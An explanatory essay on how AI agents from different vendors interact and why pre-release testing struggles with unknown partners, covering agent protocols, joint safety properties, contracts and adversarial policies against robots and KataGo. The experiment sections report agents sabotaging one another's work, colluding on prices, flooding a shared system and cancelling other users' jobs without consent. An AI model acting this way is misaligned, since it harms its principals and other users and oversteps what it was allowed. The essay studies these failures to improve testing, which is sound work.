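# Safety testing of AI agents before release when their future interaction partners are unknown

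## How agents from different vendors meet, and what a tester cannot see

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts in several steps towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model with access to tools. Its developer builds the agent or the model inside it, and its deployer puts it into service. Before release, one or both of them test how it behaves when instructions are unclear, a tool fails or somebody tries to misuse it. This is hard with one agent and harder when agents from different companies interact, because an agent's behaviour then depends partly on the other agents it deals with, called its partners, and the tester cannot know beforehand which ones those will be. Work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, computer security and AI governance.

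### One purchase, step by step

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a company that needs server hardware. The company authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 and sends it to an online marketplace where every supplier has its own seller's agent. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, so the company is the procurement agent's principal and each supplier is the principal of its seller's agent. If the buyer's and sellers' agents come from different vendors and have never interacted, they could communicate through an open standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Each agent could access its own tools and data through another open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

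The buyer's agent first has to find a seller. Under A2A, an agent's owner publishes an agent card, a machine-readable file at a fixed path on the owner's web domain. The card identifies the agent and describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate, according to *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare's (2026) guide for builders. The A2A Project's *Agent discovery* says the buyer's agent reads the card to decide whether the seller's agent suits the task and how to phrase a request.

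It then sends a message, which can hold text, files, links or structured data. The seller's agent may reply at once, but for longer work it opens a task, which is a record with an identifier and a state. The task moves from "submitted" to "working". It can pause at "input required", for example if the seller needs a delivery date, or at "authorisation required" if a step needs a credential or a person's approval. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The task's output, such as a quote or an order confirmation, is called an artifact.

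Meanwhile, the seller's agent looks up stock and prices, and the buyer's agent looks up its budget. Both may use MCP, which standardises how an agent connects to a tool or a data source, but neither sees the other's tool calls. A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. Ghumare explains that the buyer's side gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but never the seller's model, memory, tools or plan. Version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* already listed secure exchange without access to the other agent's internal state among the protocol's main goals.

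In the example from Reid and colleagues, server maintenance stretches the purchase negotiation over several days. Partway through, the company notices that it meant to authorise $10,000 and lowers the limit in its access system. Its agent, which checked the limit only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. A developer who had tested this agent only with sellers that answer within seconds would probably have missed the problem.

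### What conformance to a protocol establishes

Every message in that purchase could have followed the A2A protocol perfectly. Conformance tools check the form and sequence of messages. Ghumare describes an inspector that shows an agent's raw messages beside a validation report, a kit the project uses to test its own software libraries, and sample programs that check whether old and new versions of the protocol work together. Version 1.0 raises an error if an agent reports progress on a task before opening it, but not if a seller's agent invents a stock level in a well-formed message.

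The card has the same limits. Its list of skills consists of names, tags and examples without a defined meaning, so matching an agent to a job is still a judgement by the client's model or its own routing rules. The owner can sign the card cryptographically, and a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since. Whether the organisation behind the key deserves any trust is a separate decision, which the protocol leaves to the reader of the card. (The card's free text also enters the reading agent's model, which makes it a route for attacks.)

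The Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation, is now the steward of both A2A and MCP. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A in August, and the first stable version came out in March 2026. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026 (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). MCP, which came from Anthropic, has been there since the foundation announced its formation in December 2025 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

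How often strangers' agents meet over these protocols is uncertain. The Agentic AI Foundation, which is A2A's steward, reports in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) that the protocol has more than 150 supporting organisations and is in production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. It also describes work by Google Cloud and PayPal in which shopping agents and merchant agents use A2A from product search to order fulfilment. The foundation has an interest in the protocol's success, though. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they heard that most firms kept their outward-facing agents to narrow, tightly guarded jobs, and that few connected agents to each other by design. The server purchase is therefore better read as an early case than as ordinary business.

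### Notation

Let π stand for the agent under test and σ for a partner. Their interaction produces an outcome o(π, σ), which consists of the messages, payments and data they exchange and the state in which they leave the systems around them. Language models vary from run to run, so the same pair can produce different outcomes, and o(π, σ) is random. Let B be the set of unacceptable outcomes. For the procurement agent, B contains every outcome that includes a purchase above the current limit or a leak of the company's confidential data. The agent fails with σ when o(π, σ) is in B, and the tester wants to know which partners the agent fails with and how often.

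With more than one partner, the outcome becomes o(π, σ₁, …, σₖ). A composition is the group that ends up interacting, together with the environment its members share. In the server purchase, the composition included the marketplace, its payment system and its maintenance schedule, and the schedule affected the outcome.

Self-play runs an agent with copies of itself, which gives o(π, π), while cross-play runs it with independently built agents. Self-play is easy to set up because the developer already has everything required, but a copy shares the habits of the original. Reid and colleagues describe failures in which agents from two organisations interpret a term such as "delivery" or "place order" differently. Two copies of one agent would mostly interpret it the same way, so a developer could run self-play for weeks without seeing that failure.

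### Counting the combinations

If 200 agents are in service, they form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs and 200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400 triples. Triples matter because a purchase can easily involve a third agent, for payment or transport.

A single developer only has to test the combinations that include its own agent, which are 199 of the pairs and 19,701 of the triples. Running each triple a hundred times, to allow for random variation in the outcomes, would take just under two million runs. This is expensive, but the cost of computing alone would not rule it out for a large company. Access is the harder obstacle because the developer does not have the other 199 agents and cannot copy them into a laboratory.

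The 200 products also change over time. Whenever one changes, the 199 pairs and 19,701 triples that include it are untested with the new version. If each product changes once a month, this happens six or seven times a day. The 200 products also amount to more than 200 agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes enterprise platforms on which each business customer configures its own agents. On HubSpot's platform, customers fill in prompt templates and decide which actions need a person's approval. The platform's developer cannot foresee every use, and customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

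Nearly all the agents in the index run on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the counts may exaggerate the variety. Staufer and colleagues accept that this concentration could simplify evaluation, but they point out that safety-critical behaviour also comes from planning, tools, memory and policies. For example, the procurement agent's fault lay in when it checked its limit, and a seller's agent on the same model could have had a quite different routine.

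No count includes partners built after the test. How much this matters depends on how an agent finds its partners. IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a July Internet-Draft, distinguishes discovery before a task from discovery during one. Before a task, an agent can find partners through, for example, a local file or a fixed address. During a task, it queries a directory when a need arises. A tester can at least read the local file. With discovery during a task, the possible partners are whatever agents the directory lists at that moment, which may include one that went online that morning.

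### Three settings and the joint evaluation gap

A tester's options for dealing with unknown partners depend on who has authority over those partners. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) distinguish closed systems under unified control from open systems that connect agents from many developers. Reid and colleagues make finer distinctions, based on the minimum governance shared by any two agents in an interaction.

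Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent, sets their permissions and controls the infrastructure, so it can access and test the whole composition. The test still isn't easy, because groups of agents behave in ways that no member shows alone.

Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept a common framework, either by mutual agreement or because an intermediary such as a marketplace imposes it. The framework can set message formats and provide for shared logs and dispute resolution. Each organisation still governs only its own agents and sees little of the others'. Reid and colleagues identify a "joint evaluation gap" in this arrangement, meaning that no single participant can evaluate the composed system. A developer cannot inspect its counterparties' agents or run them in its own sandbox, and it knows too little about them to simulate them accurately.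 Joint testing under the framework can close the gap. If the framework offers no shared test environment, or if membership is open and the partners are unknown in advance, the developer has to test against partners it builds itself, possibly copies of its own agent. Reid and colleagues consider this the weaker method because the results depend heavily on the developer's assumptions about how others build agents.

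In *open environments* no framework binds the two sides. A deployer may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all. Of the 30 agents in the index, 21 have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as possibly hostile and testing against a capable adversary. They add that a good sandbox record is weaker evidence here, since a partner with something to gain may behave well only until the stakes are real.

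The deployer chooses the setting when it decides where to send the agent, but that setting may change. An agent that follows a link from its partner can leave the marketplace in the middle of a task and continue in the open, where the marketplace tests no longer match its situation. The marketplace itself can also change over time. Reid and colleagues imagine a reservation agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers compete for the same scarce slots, and their strategies have adapted. The original test result is now weak evidence of how the agent will behave, even though the agent hasn't changed.

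### What developers disclose

A developer that cannot test its agent's future partners could still read what the makers of those partners publish about their own tests. For the index, Staufer and colleagues collected such information on 30 widely used, general-purpose agents, as of 31 December 2025.

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Support MCP | 20 |
| Support A2A | 6 |
| Disclose no internal safety results | 25 |
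| Have no public information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Have a system card (a published safety report) for the agent itself | 4 |

The protocol counts predate A2A's first stable version and may well be higher now. All six agents with A2A support were enterprise platforms, so the products most likely to interact with unknown agents over A2A came from the category that discloses least about safety. The index has eight safety fields for each agent, 240 in all, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Among enterprise agents, 66% of the applicable fields were empty, compared with 44% among chat agents. The information developers do publish is often about the underlying model, and few evaluations cover the agent with its tools and memory.

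A company may have run a test even where the field is empty. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and correspondence, ran no experiments, and had heard back from only 23% of the companies when they published. Some of the missing results probably exist in company files, but the developer on the other side of an A2A connection can't see them and has to decide what to test without them.

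## Safety properties one agent can guarantee alone, and those that depend on the others

A developer can guarantee some of its agent's safety properties without knowing the agent's future partners. If the company's payment system refuses every purchase above the current limit, the procurement agent cannot overspend with any seller. But whether the servers arrive depends on the seller shipping them.

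### The two definitions

As before, π is the agent under test, o(π, σ) is the outcome and B is the set of unacceptable outcomes. Here σ stands for one partner or for all of them together. A safety property is the requirement that the outcome stays outside B. The property is *unilateral* if

∃π ∀σ: o(π, σ) ∉ B

A single agent can guarantee a safety property if it can keep the outcome acceptable whatever its partners do. The property is *joint* if no single agent can do this but some group can, provided every member plays its part. Some requirements are neither because no group could meet them, such as a requirement that two buyers both get the last server.

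Both definitions describe what is possible in a given environment, so a badly built agent may still lack a unilateral property. Its developer can then repair the agent and check the repair without anyone else's help, whereas no repair to one agent is enough to guarantee a joint property.

For every possible partner σ there may be an agent π that works correctly with it, even though no single agent works correctly with all of them. Suppose an order form accepts a delivery date only as two numbers, and some sellers read 03/04 as 3 April while others read it as 4 March. A developer who knows which convention the seller uses can build an agent that fills in the form correctly, but otherwise the developer can only guess. If the form also accepts the month as a word, one agent can fill it in correctly for every seller.

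### Security values and coalitions

Game theory has a numerical version of the same idea. A player's security value is the highest payoff that the player can guarantee against any opponents:

max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ)

Let the payoff be 1 for an acceptable outcome and 0 for an outcome in B. The expected payoff u(π, σ) is then the probability of an acceptable outcome, and a strictly unilateral property has a security value of 1. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice can lose, but choosing uniformly at random holds the chance of a loss to one in three against every opponent, so the security value for avoiding a loss is 2/3. Agents built on language models will rarely reach exactly 1, so a developer has to decide how high a failure rate to accept against the worst partner. Worst-case scoring also starts from this decision.

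Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman's alternating-time temporal logic adds time and coalitions. Its basic formula, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩□safe, means that the members of a coalition C have strategies that keep the system safe at every future step, whatever everyone else does. These strategies respond to events as they happen. A property is unilateral if the formula holds when C is a single agent, and joint if it holds only for a larger coalition. The procurement agent could have guaranteed its property alone by checking its limit again before paying, but its strategy was to check only once, at the start.

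The logic also shows why ownership matters. If one organisation runs every agent in C, it can impose the necessary strategies. With several owners, somebody has to get them to choose strategies that fit together. The formula only establishes that suitable strategies exist. In the date example, two agents that both put the day first are fine, as are two that both put the month first, but independent developers may well pick one of each. (Published reference agents, or seeds, are one proposed way of steering developers to the same choice.)

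### Contracts: "if partners do A, I ensure G"

A developer can rarely promise much that holds with every conceivable partner, but it can more often promise that its agent ensures a property G as long as its partners satisfy an assumption A. This conditional promise is an assume-guarantee contract, an idea that *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) traces to the analysis of concurrent software. If A admits every possible partner, the contract is a unilateral guarantee. Excluding more partners makes G easier to ensure but makes the promise less useful when partners are unknown.

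Two contracts fit together when each side's guarantee covers the other side's assumption. Although each guarantee then depends on the other, the reasoning is valid for properties of the form "nothing bad happens" if each side keeps its promise at every step until the other has broken its own. Under that condition, neither side can be the first to break its promise. The same reasoning fails for progress properties, which require that something eventually happens. If a buyer pays for servers only after shipment and the seller ships them only after payment, both honour their contracts, but the servers are never shipped.

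Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed for self-driving cars in 2017, is a contract with numbers in it. For one car following another, it sets a minimum gap:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

The rear car drives at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its response time ρ if it is still accelerating at the highest permitted rate a. The third term is its stopping distance once it brakes at b_min, the least braking it is guaranteed to apply. The last term is the front car's stopping distance at b_max, the hardest braking the rear car has to allow for. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

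One car follows another, both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at no less than 4 m/s². The assumption A is that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s², and the guarantee G is that the rear car doesn't hit it. To meet G, the rear car needs a gap of at least 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

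If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car no longer has the 25 metres that the formula subtracted. It needs about 65 metres to stop, so it may crash even though it kept the required gap throughout. "No crash" is therefore a joint property. A car boxed in on a motorway is a simpler example, since any neighbour can swerve into it. "Not at fault", with fault defined as breaking the RSS rules, is unilateral, because each car can keep the rules whatever the others do. If every car keeps them and the physical assumptions hold, there should be no crash. A court might define fault differently.

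A contract must state both what an agent assumes about others and what it guarantees about its own behavior. Li and colleagues point out that IEEE 2846-2022, a standard for automated driving, lists assumptions that a car's safety model must make about other road users, but does not prescribe how the car itself should behave or guarantee that conforming cars are safe together.

A car can measure its distance to the car ahead, but a buyer's agent cannot look inside the seller's agent to check that it satisfies A. The developer therefore has to test the agent with partners that satisfy A, and also test whether it notices when a partner stops doing so. An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measured this second ability. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts,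 one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so honest scouts would eventually contradict the liar. As the rate of lying rose, the accuracy of Claude Mythos 5's routing decisions stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Even the best possible listener would depend on the honest scouts, because if all four gave the same false reports, it would have nothing to compare them with.

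### Four harder cases

*Never sending card details without the principal's approval* is a unilateral property, because a developer can keep the card number in a separate program that releases it only after approval. A hostile partner may then trick the model into asking for the number, but not into sending it. An agent that holds the number in its model's context lacks this protection, but the property is still unilateral because the developer could add it. A slightly different property, "no stranger ever obtains the card details", becomes joint after the first approved payment, because the seller then has the number and may leak it.

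An agent can guarantee on its own that it won't join a price agreement if joining means exchanging promises, since it can decline every such proposal and send none. Joining is harder to define when sellers only watch each other's public prices. A seller's agent could rule out even silent coordination by setting its price from its own costs alone, but it would then lose sales whenever a rival cut prices for a legitimate reason, and many principals would not accept that.

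Whether a safety property is unilateral or joint can depend on the agent's resources. Take *competitive market prices*, and suppose the product costs every seller 10 and the other sellers have agreed to charge 15. A seller with enough stock for the whole market can keep the price at 10 for every buyer by charging 10 itself, so the property is unilateral for that seller, though it makes no profit. A seller with stock for only an eighth of the market cannot do this, because the remaining buyers still pay 15.

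In a shared fishery, one boat can guarantee how much it catches, but not that the stock survives. Suppose ten boats fish a stock that replaces 100 tonnes a year, so it survives if each boat takes 10. If one boat stays in harbour all year and the other nine take 20 tonnes each, they still catch 180 tonnes, more than the stock can replace. However, one boat with large enough nets could ruin the fishery even if the other nine behaved well.

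### When every pair passes and the group fails

Some joint properties fail only in large groups. Suppose 100 agents use a service that can handle 300 requests a second. Each agent is limited to 10 requests a second and sends only 5, so it passes its developer's test. Tests of pairs also pass, as do tests of any group of up to 60 agents, which send at most 300 requests a second in total. But all 100 agents together send 500 requests a second and overload the service.

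No single agent is responsible. If one stopped sending requests, the other 99 would still send 495. Testing by replacing one agent at a time would therefore not link the problem to any one of them either.

Li and colleagues call a set of agents compatible only if every arrangement of its members is acceptable, whatever its size and even if one design appears many times. By this definition, the agent that sends 5 requests a second isn't compatible even with itself, because 61 copies overload the service. At any fixed rate above zero, enough copies will overload it. A design can pass only if it sends requests more slowly as the service nears capacity, or if something outside the agents limits their number or their total load.

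Industry often operates without such a proof. Li and colleagues give the example of small power sources connected to an electricity grid. A standard requires manufacturers to test each one against a common set of grid conditions. This works well in practice, although nobody has formally proved that the connected system is safe. But grid engineers have long experience of how their systems behave, and no comparable record exists for agents from different vendors.

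Knowledge, like load, can accumulate across a group of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits other agents had shared on a message board. Testing one of these agents alone would have understated what it could do in the group.

### Anthropic's experiments

Proving that a property is joint requires an argument from the structure of the situation, as with the fishery, because the definition rules out every possible π and an experiment tries only a few. Experiments can still show how existing agents behave in such situations and whether some other arrangement would have worked.

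In August 2026, Anthropic reported tests in which agents had conflicting tasks on one codebase. Three instances of the same Claude model had to port a Python program on a shared machine, each to a different target language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

All the models Anthropic tested began to sabotage the other agents' work. They disabled user accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all agreed; and no settlement. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or no settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

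No group of agents could have satisfied all three principals, but each agent could have guaranteed alone that it would not sabotage anyone, because it could have stopped and asked a person. The models committed sabotage anyway, in response to their partners. A developer that tested one of these agents alone on the same migration would have seen a routine programming job. So even properties that an agent can in principle guarantee alone need to be tested with partners.

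The 98% figure counts how runs ended. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce, and a developer that regards any lockout as unacceptable would count those runs as failures. The figure also comes from self-play among three copies of Mythos 5, so it is weak evidence of how one copy would act when facing two agents that keep escalating. Anthropic based the set-up on something it had seen in real use, but doesn't report how often such conflicts occur there.

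In the pricing games, three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each was told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. However, strong competition would also lead sellers with identical costs to charge identical prices, though close to 10, and Anthropic reports neither the price level nor the number of games. The evidence for explicit agreement is therefore much stronger than the evidence for silent coordination.

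In a further experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They soon flooded the system with programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. This is the same overload as in the arithmetic above, but here the agents chose the request rate themselves.

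Shared habits probably made the congestion worse. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents on the same model independently gave a branch of their code the same name. Agents this similar will also tend to choose the same moment and the same aggressive request rate. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different backgrounds and presumably won't all be Claudes. That variety might reduce the congestion, but it could also make agreements such as the truces harder to reach.

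### "Worse Together"

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) asked in *Worse Together* how much a group loses when each person has a separate agent. They compared a coordinator, one agent that serves everybody, with teams in which each agent serves one user. Some teams could exchange messages, while the "silent" teams could not. Because the coordinator and the teams ran on the same model, a performance gap between them suggests a loss from using several agents rather than a lack of skill.

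The experiments used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios across four environments. In one, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, callers to a fully booked clinic needed urgent appointments, so somebody had to move and rebook a routine patient. The other two were a queue for merging code before a deadline and a set of group orders and bookings. The results below are for Claude Opus 5.

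| Environment and measure | Coordinator | Team with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the optimum | 64% | 30% |
| Code queue: value merged, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

More communication evidently does not always help. Silent teams managed only 7% in the budget environment, but in the clinic the silent team beat the team with messages by 11.5 percentage points for this model, perhaps because its agents could still read shared patient notes.

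The failures differed by environment. In the budget scenarios, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. A test with only four agents would have missed most of this decline. In the group orders, each scenario had one user with a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed team runs, but that agent had the request in view when ordering in only 47–67%.

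Paliskara and colleagues also found arrangements in which teams did well, as the definition of a joint property also requires. When every clinic agent was told not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. But someone with authority over every agent gave them all these instructions together, and a vendor in an open marketplace can instruct only its own agents.

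For the group orders, the most useful remedy was a change to the ordering system rather than to the agents. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. A platform can impose such a check on any vendor's agents, including agents it has never seen.

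The study measures group performance more than harm, although missed urgent appointments come close to harm and nine of the group-order scenarios involve a safety-related request. Each team ran on a single model, so the results do not cover teams that mix models from several vendors. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running it once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and few developers could afford to repeat that for many combinations of partners.

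Anthropic found a similar gap in a much simpler task. It divided the facts relevant to a decision among four agents so that the facts given to all four favoured the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, and groups using the other models did so in 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

### Restricting the agent until the property is unilateral

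One could argue that some safety properties depend on other agents only because the agent being tested has too much freedom, and that it could guarantee any of them alone if its developer restricted it enough. For example, an agent that never pays anyone cannot overspend, and one that never talks to competitors cannot agree on prices with them.

Restricting an agent's actions works for properties of its own conduct, which it could mostly guarantee alone anyway, but not for the state of a shared resource. Keeping one boat in harbour does not save the fish if other boats keep overfishing, and an agent that stops sending requests does not relieve a service that other agents are overloading. Restriction only replaces "the stock survives" with "my boat did not deplete it". That may be a sensible promise for a developer to make, similar to replacing "no crash" with "not at fault", but the fishery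 can still collapse while the promise is kept.

A shared property can hold if every agent accepts the same restriction. If 100 agents are limited to 3 requests a second each, together they can't exceed the service's limit of 300. But this contract assumes that there are at most 100 agents and that all of them comply. It also leaves four-fifths of the capacity unused when only 20 agents are active. With 1,000 agents, the safe limit would be less than one request every three seconds per agent, which may be too slow for the task. Li and colleagues describe the same problem with hand-made rules for dividing responsibility among robots, which become either more conservative or impossible to satisfy as the number of robots grows.

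Cars face a similar trade-off. If the rear car allowed for the front car stopping dead, it would need the gap of 65 metres instead of 40. With cars 5 metres long travelling at 20 metres per second, a lane would then carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590, roughly a third fewer. The longer gap would still not protect a car from another car swerving into it from the side.

Some models already seem to restrict themselves in this way. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together over 12 hours. Agents running two older models worked on the same files, and many of their changes conflicted and never entered the shared program. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, so they collaborated little. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes into the program. All the games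 were bad, so the experiment can't show how much working separately reduced quality.

Giving one agent the power to overrule the others, like restricting it, can bring it closer to guaranteeing a result alone. In the computing-budget scenarios, any agent could cancel the others' jobs. Opus 5 agents never did so without consent, whereas agents on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. However, the other users never agreed to let an agent overrule them, and the approach works only while the other agents hold back. In Anthropic's codebase experiment, agents that could lock each other out used that power against each other.

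## Why a strong record against many partners does not exclude failure against one

An agent's success with thousands of test partners is good evidence of how it will do with similar partners, but much weaker evidence of how it will do against a partner built to defeat it. Such a partner follows an *adversarial policy*, a way of acting found by searching for whatever makes one particular agent fail. In simulated robot contests and the board game Go, researchers have trained adversarial policies that beat strong programs most of the time, although the adversaries were otherwise poor players.

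### The argument, premise by premise

*The agent is fixed at release.* Developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults. But a frozen agent responds to the same history with the same probabilities every time. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that this turns a two-player game into a one-player problem, which an attacker can solve by trial and error with standard reinforcement learning. In our notation, π stays constant while the attacker looks for the σ that makes an outcome in B most likely.

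*The agent's record comes from partners that were not looking for its weaknesses.* The sellers in a developer's test marketplace are trying to sell servers. Some may be difficult or dishonest, but none has practised against this buyer's agent a million times.

*A partner that tries many approaches can steer the agent into rare situations.* Suppose the procurement agent rechecks its spending limit before every payment, except when a seller splits an order into many parts and changes the currency halfway through. Ordinary sellers rarely do both. A seller's agent that tries thousands of variations may find this combination and can then use it in every deal.

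*An agent with a high average score can therefore still fail almost every time against one partner.* Suppose one partner in 10,000 makes the agent fail 97% of the time and the agent never fails with the others. Its average failure rate is about 0.01%. A test with 3,000 randomly drawn partners would miss the dangerous one about 74% of the time, and a test that included it would probably record one failure in 3,000. After release, the partner's owner can send any number of copies to the agent, so the partner's share of the test population no longer limits how often the agent meets it.

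These premises show only that such a failure is possible. A well-trained agent might have no such weakness, or one that is too hard to find. Self-play gives some reason for optimism because the agent always faces an opponent trained to win. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Gleave and colleagues tested that hope on simulated robots. They took existing agents, trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps, and trained a new opponent against each. Each opponent could see what its victim did but not the victim's network weights. It earned a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's total, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

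In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of bouts, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of bouts against the runner, so strange behavior alone was not enough to beat it. A tester who had tried a few odd opponents like these would have found the runner robust.

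Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value, so the runner could no longer see the blocker. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of bouts, but it lost 78% of bouts against the ordinary blocker, up from 47% when it could see the blocker. The adversary had evidently been winning through what the runner saw of it, and the same information that helped the runner against ordinary blockers made it vulnerable to this one.

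In sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls loses at once, adversaries won only 62% and 45% of bouts against two of the three victims, less than ordinary opponents did. They did much worse against four-legged robots, whose bodies give an opponent fewer joint positions to manipulate.

Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, the new adversary won at least as often as the first had before the retraining, this time by lying in the runner's way and tripping it.

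### The attack on KataGo

The robots were below human ability, so they may have lost because they weren't very good. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board, trying to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

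The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy can, but could not read its weights. During games, their adversary could only place stones or pass. It learned by repeatedly playing a frozen KataGo, and it used KataGo's own network to predict replies when it looked ahead. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the strongest KataGo and learn little, so Wang and colleagues started with early, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

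The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. But repeating the training against the repaired program produced another adversary, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and detected the danger too late, often one move before the capture.

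This second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which Wang and colleagues estimate is about 14% of the computing used for KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, at which they judge KataGo to be much stronger than the best human players. KataGo lost less often when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

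The adversary on its own did poorly against other strong Go programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People using its method did far better. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat Leela Zero, and other players have since used the same trick against several leading programs. An attacker therefore doesn't always need access to the target if it can practise on a similar system and somebody understands why the attack works.

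KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse games. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either flaw before. Few agents built on language models will have a longer or more demanding record when they meet their first real partner.

### Three attempts to repair the program

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

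KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings on the board. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which the program learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved program. Their third defence was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the convolutional networks that Go programs normally use.

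| Defence | New adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's | Positions the program examines per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (KataGo, May 2024) | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| Ring positions in training (KataGo, May 2024) | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
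| Vision transformer | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The compute shares include the training of the earlier adversaries from which the new ones started. This explains the 467% figure, because the vision transformer was trained only briefly, and adapting the original adversary to it took less compute than that training.

All the adversaries in the table still capture rings, with variations that a human player would barely notice. Another adversary, trained against the December 2023 version of KataGo, found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but did less well when KataGo looked further ahead.

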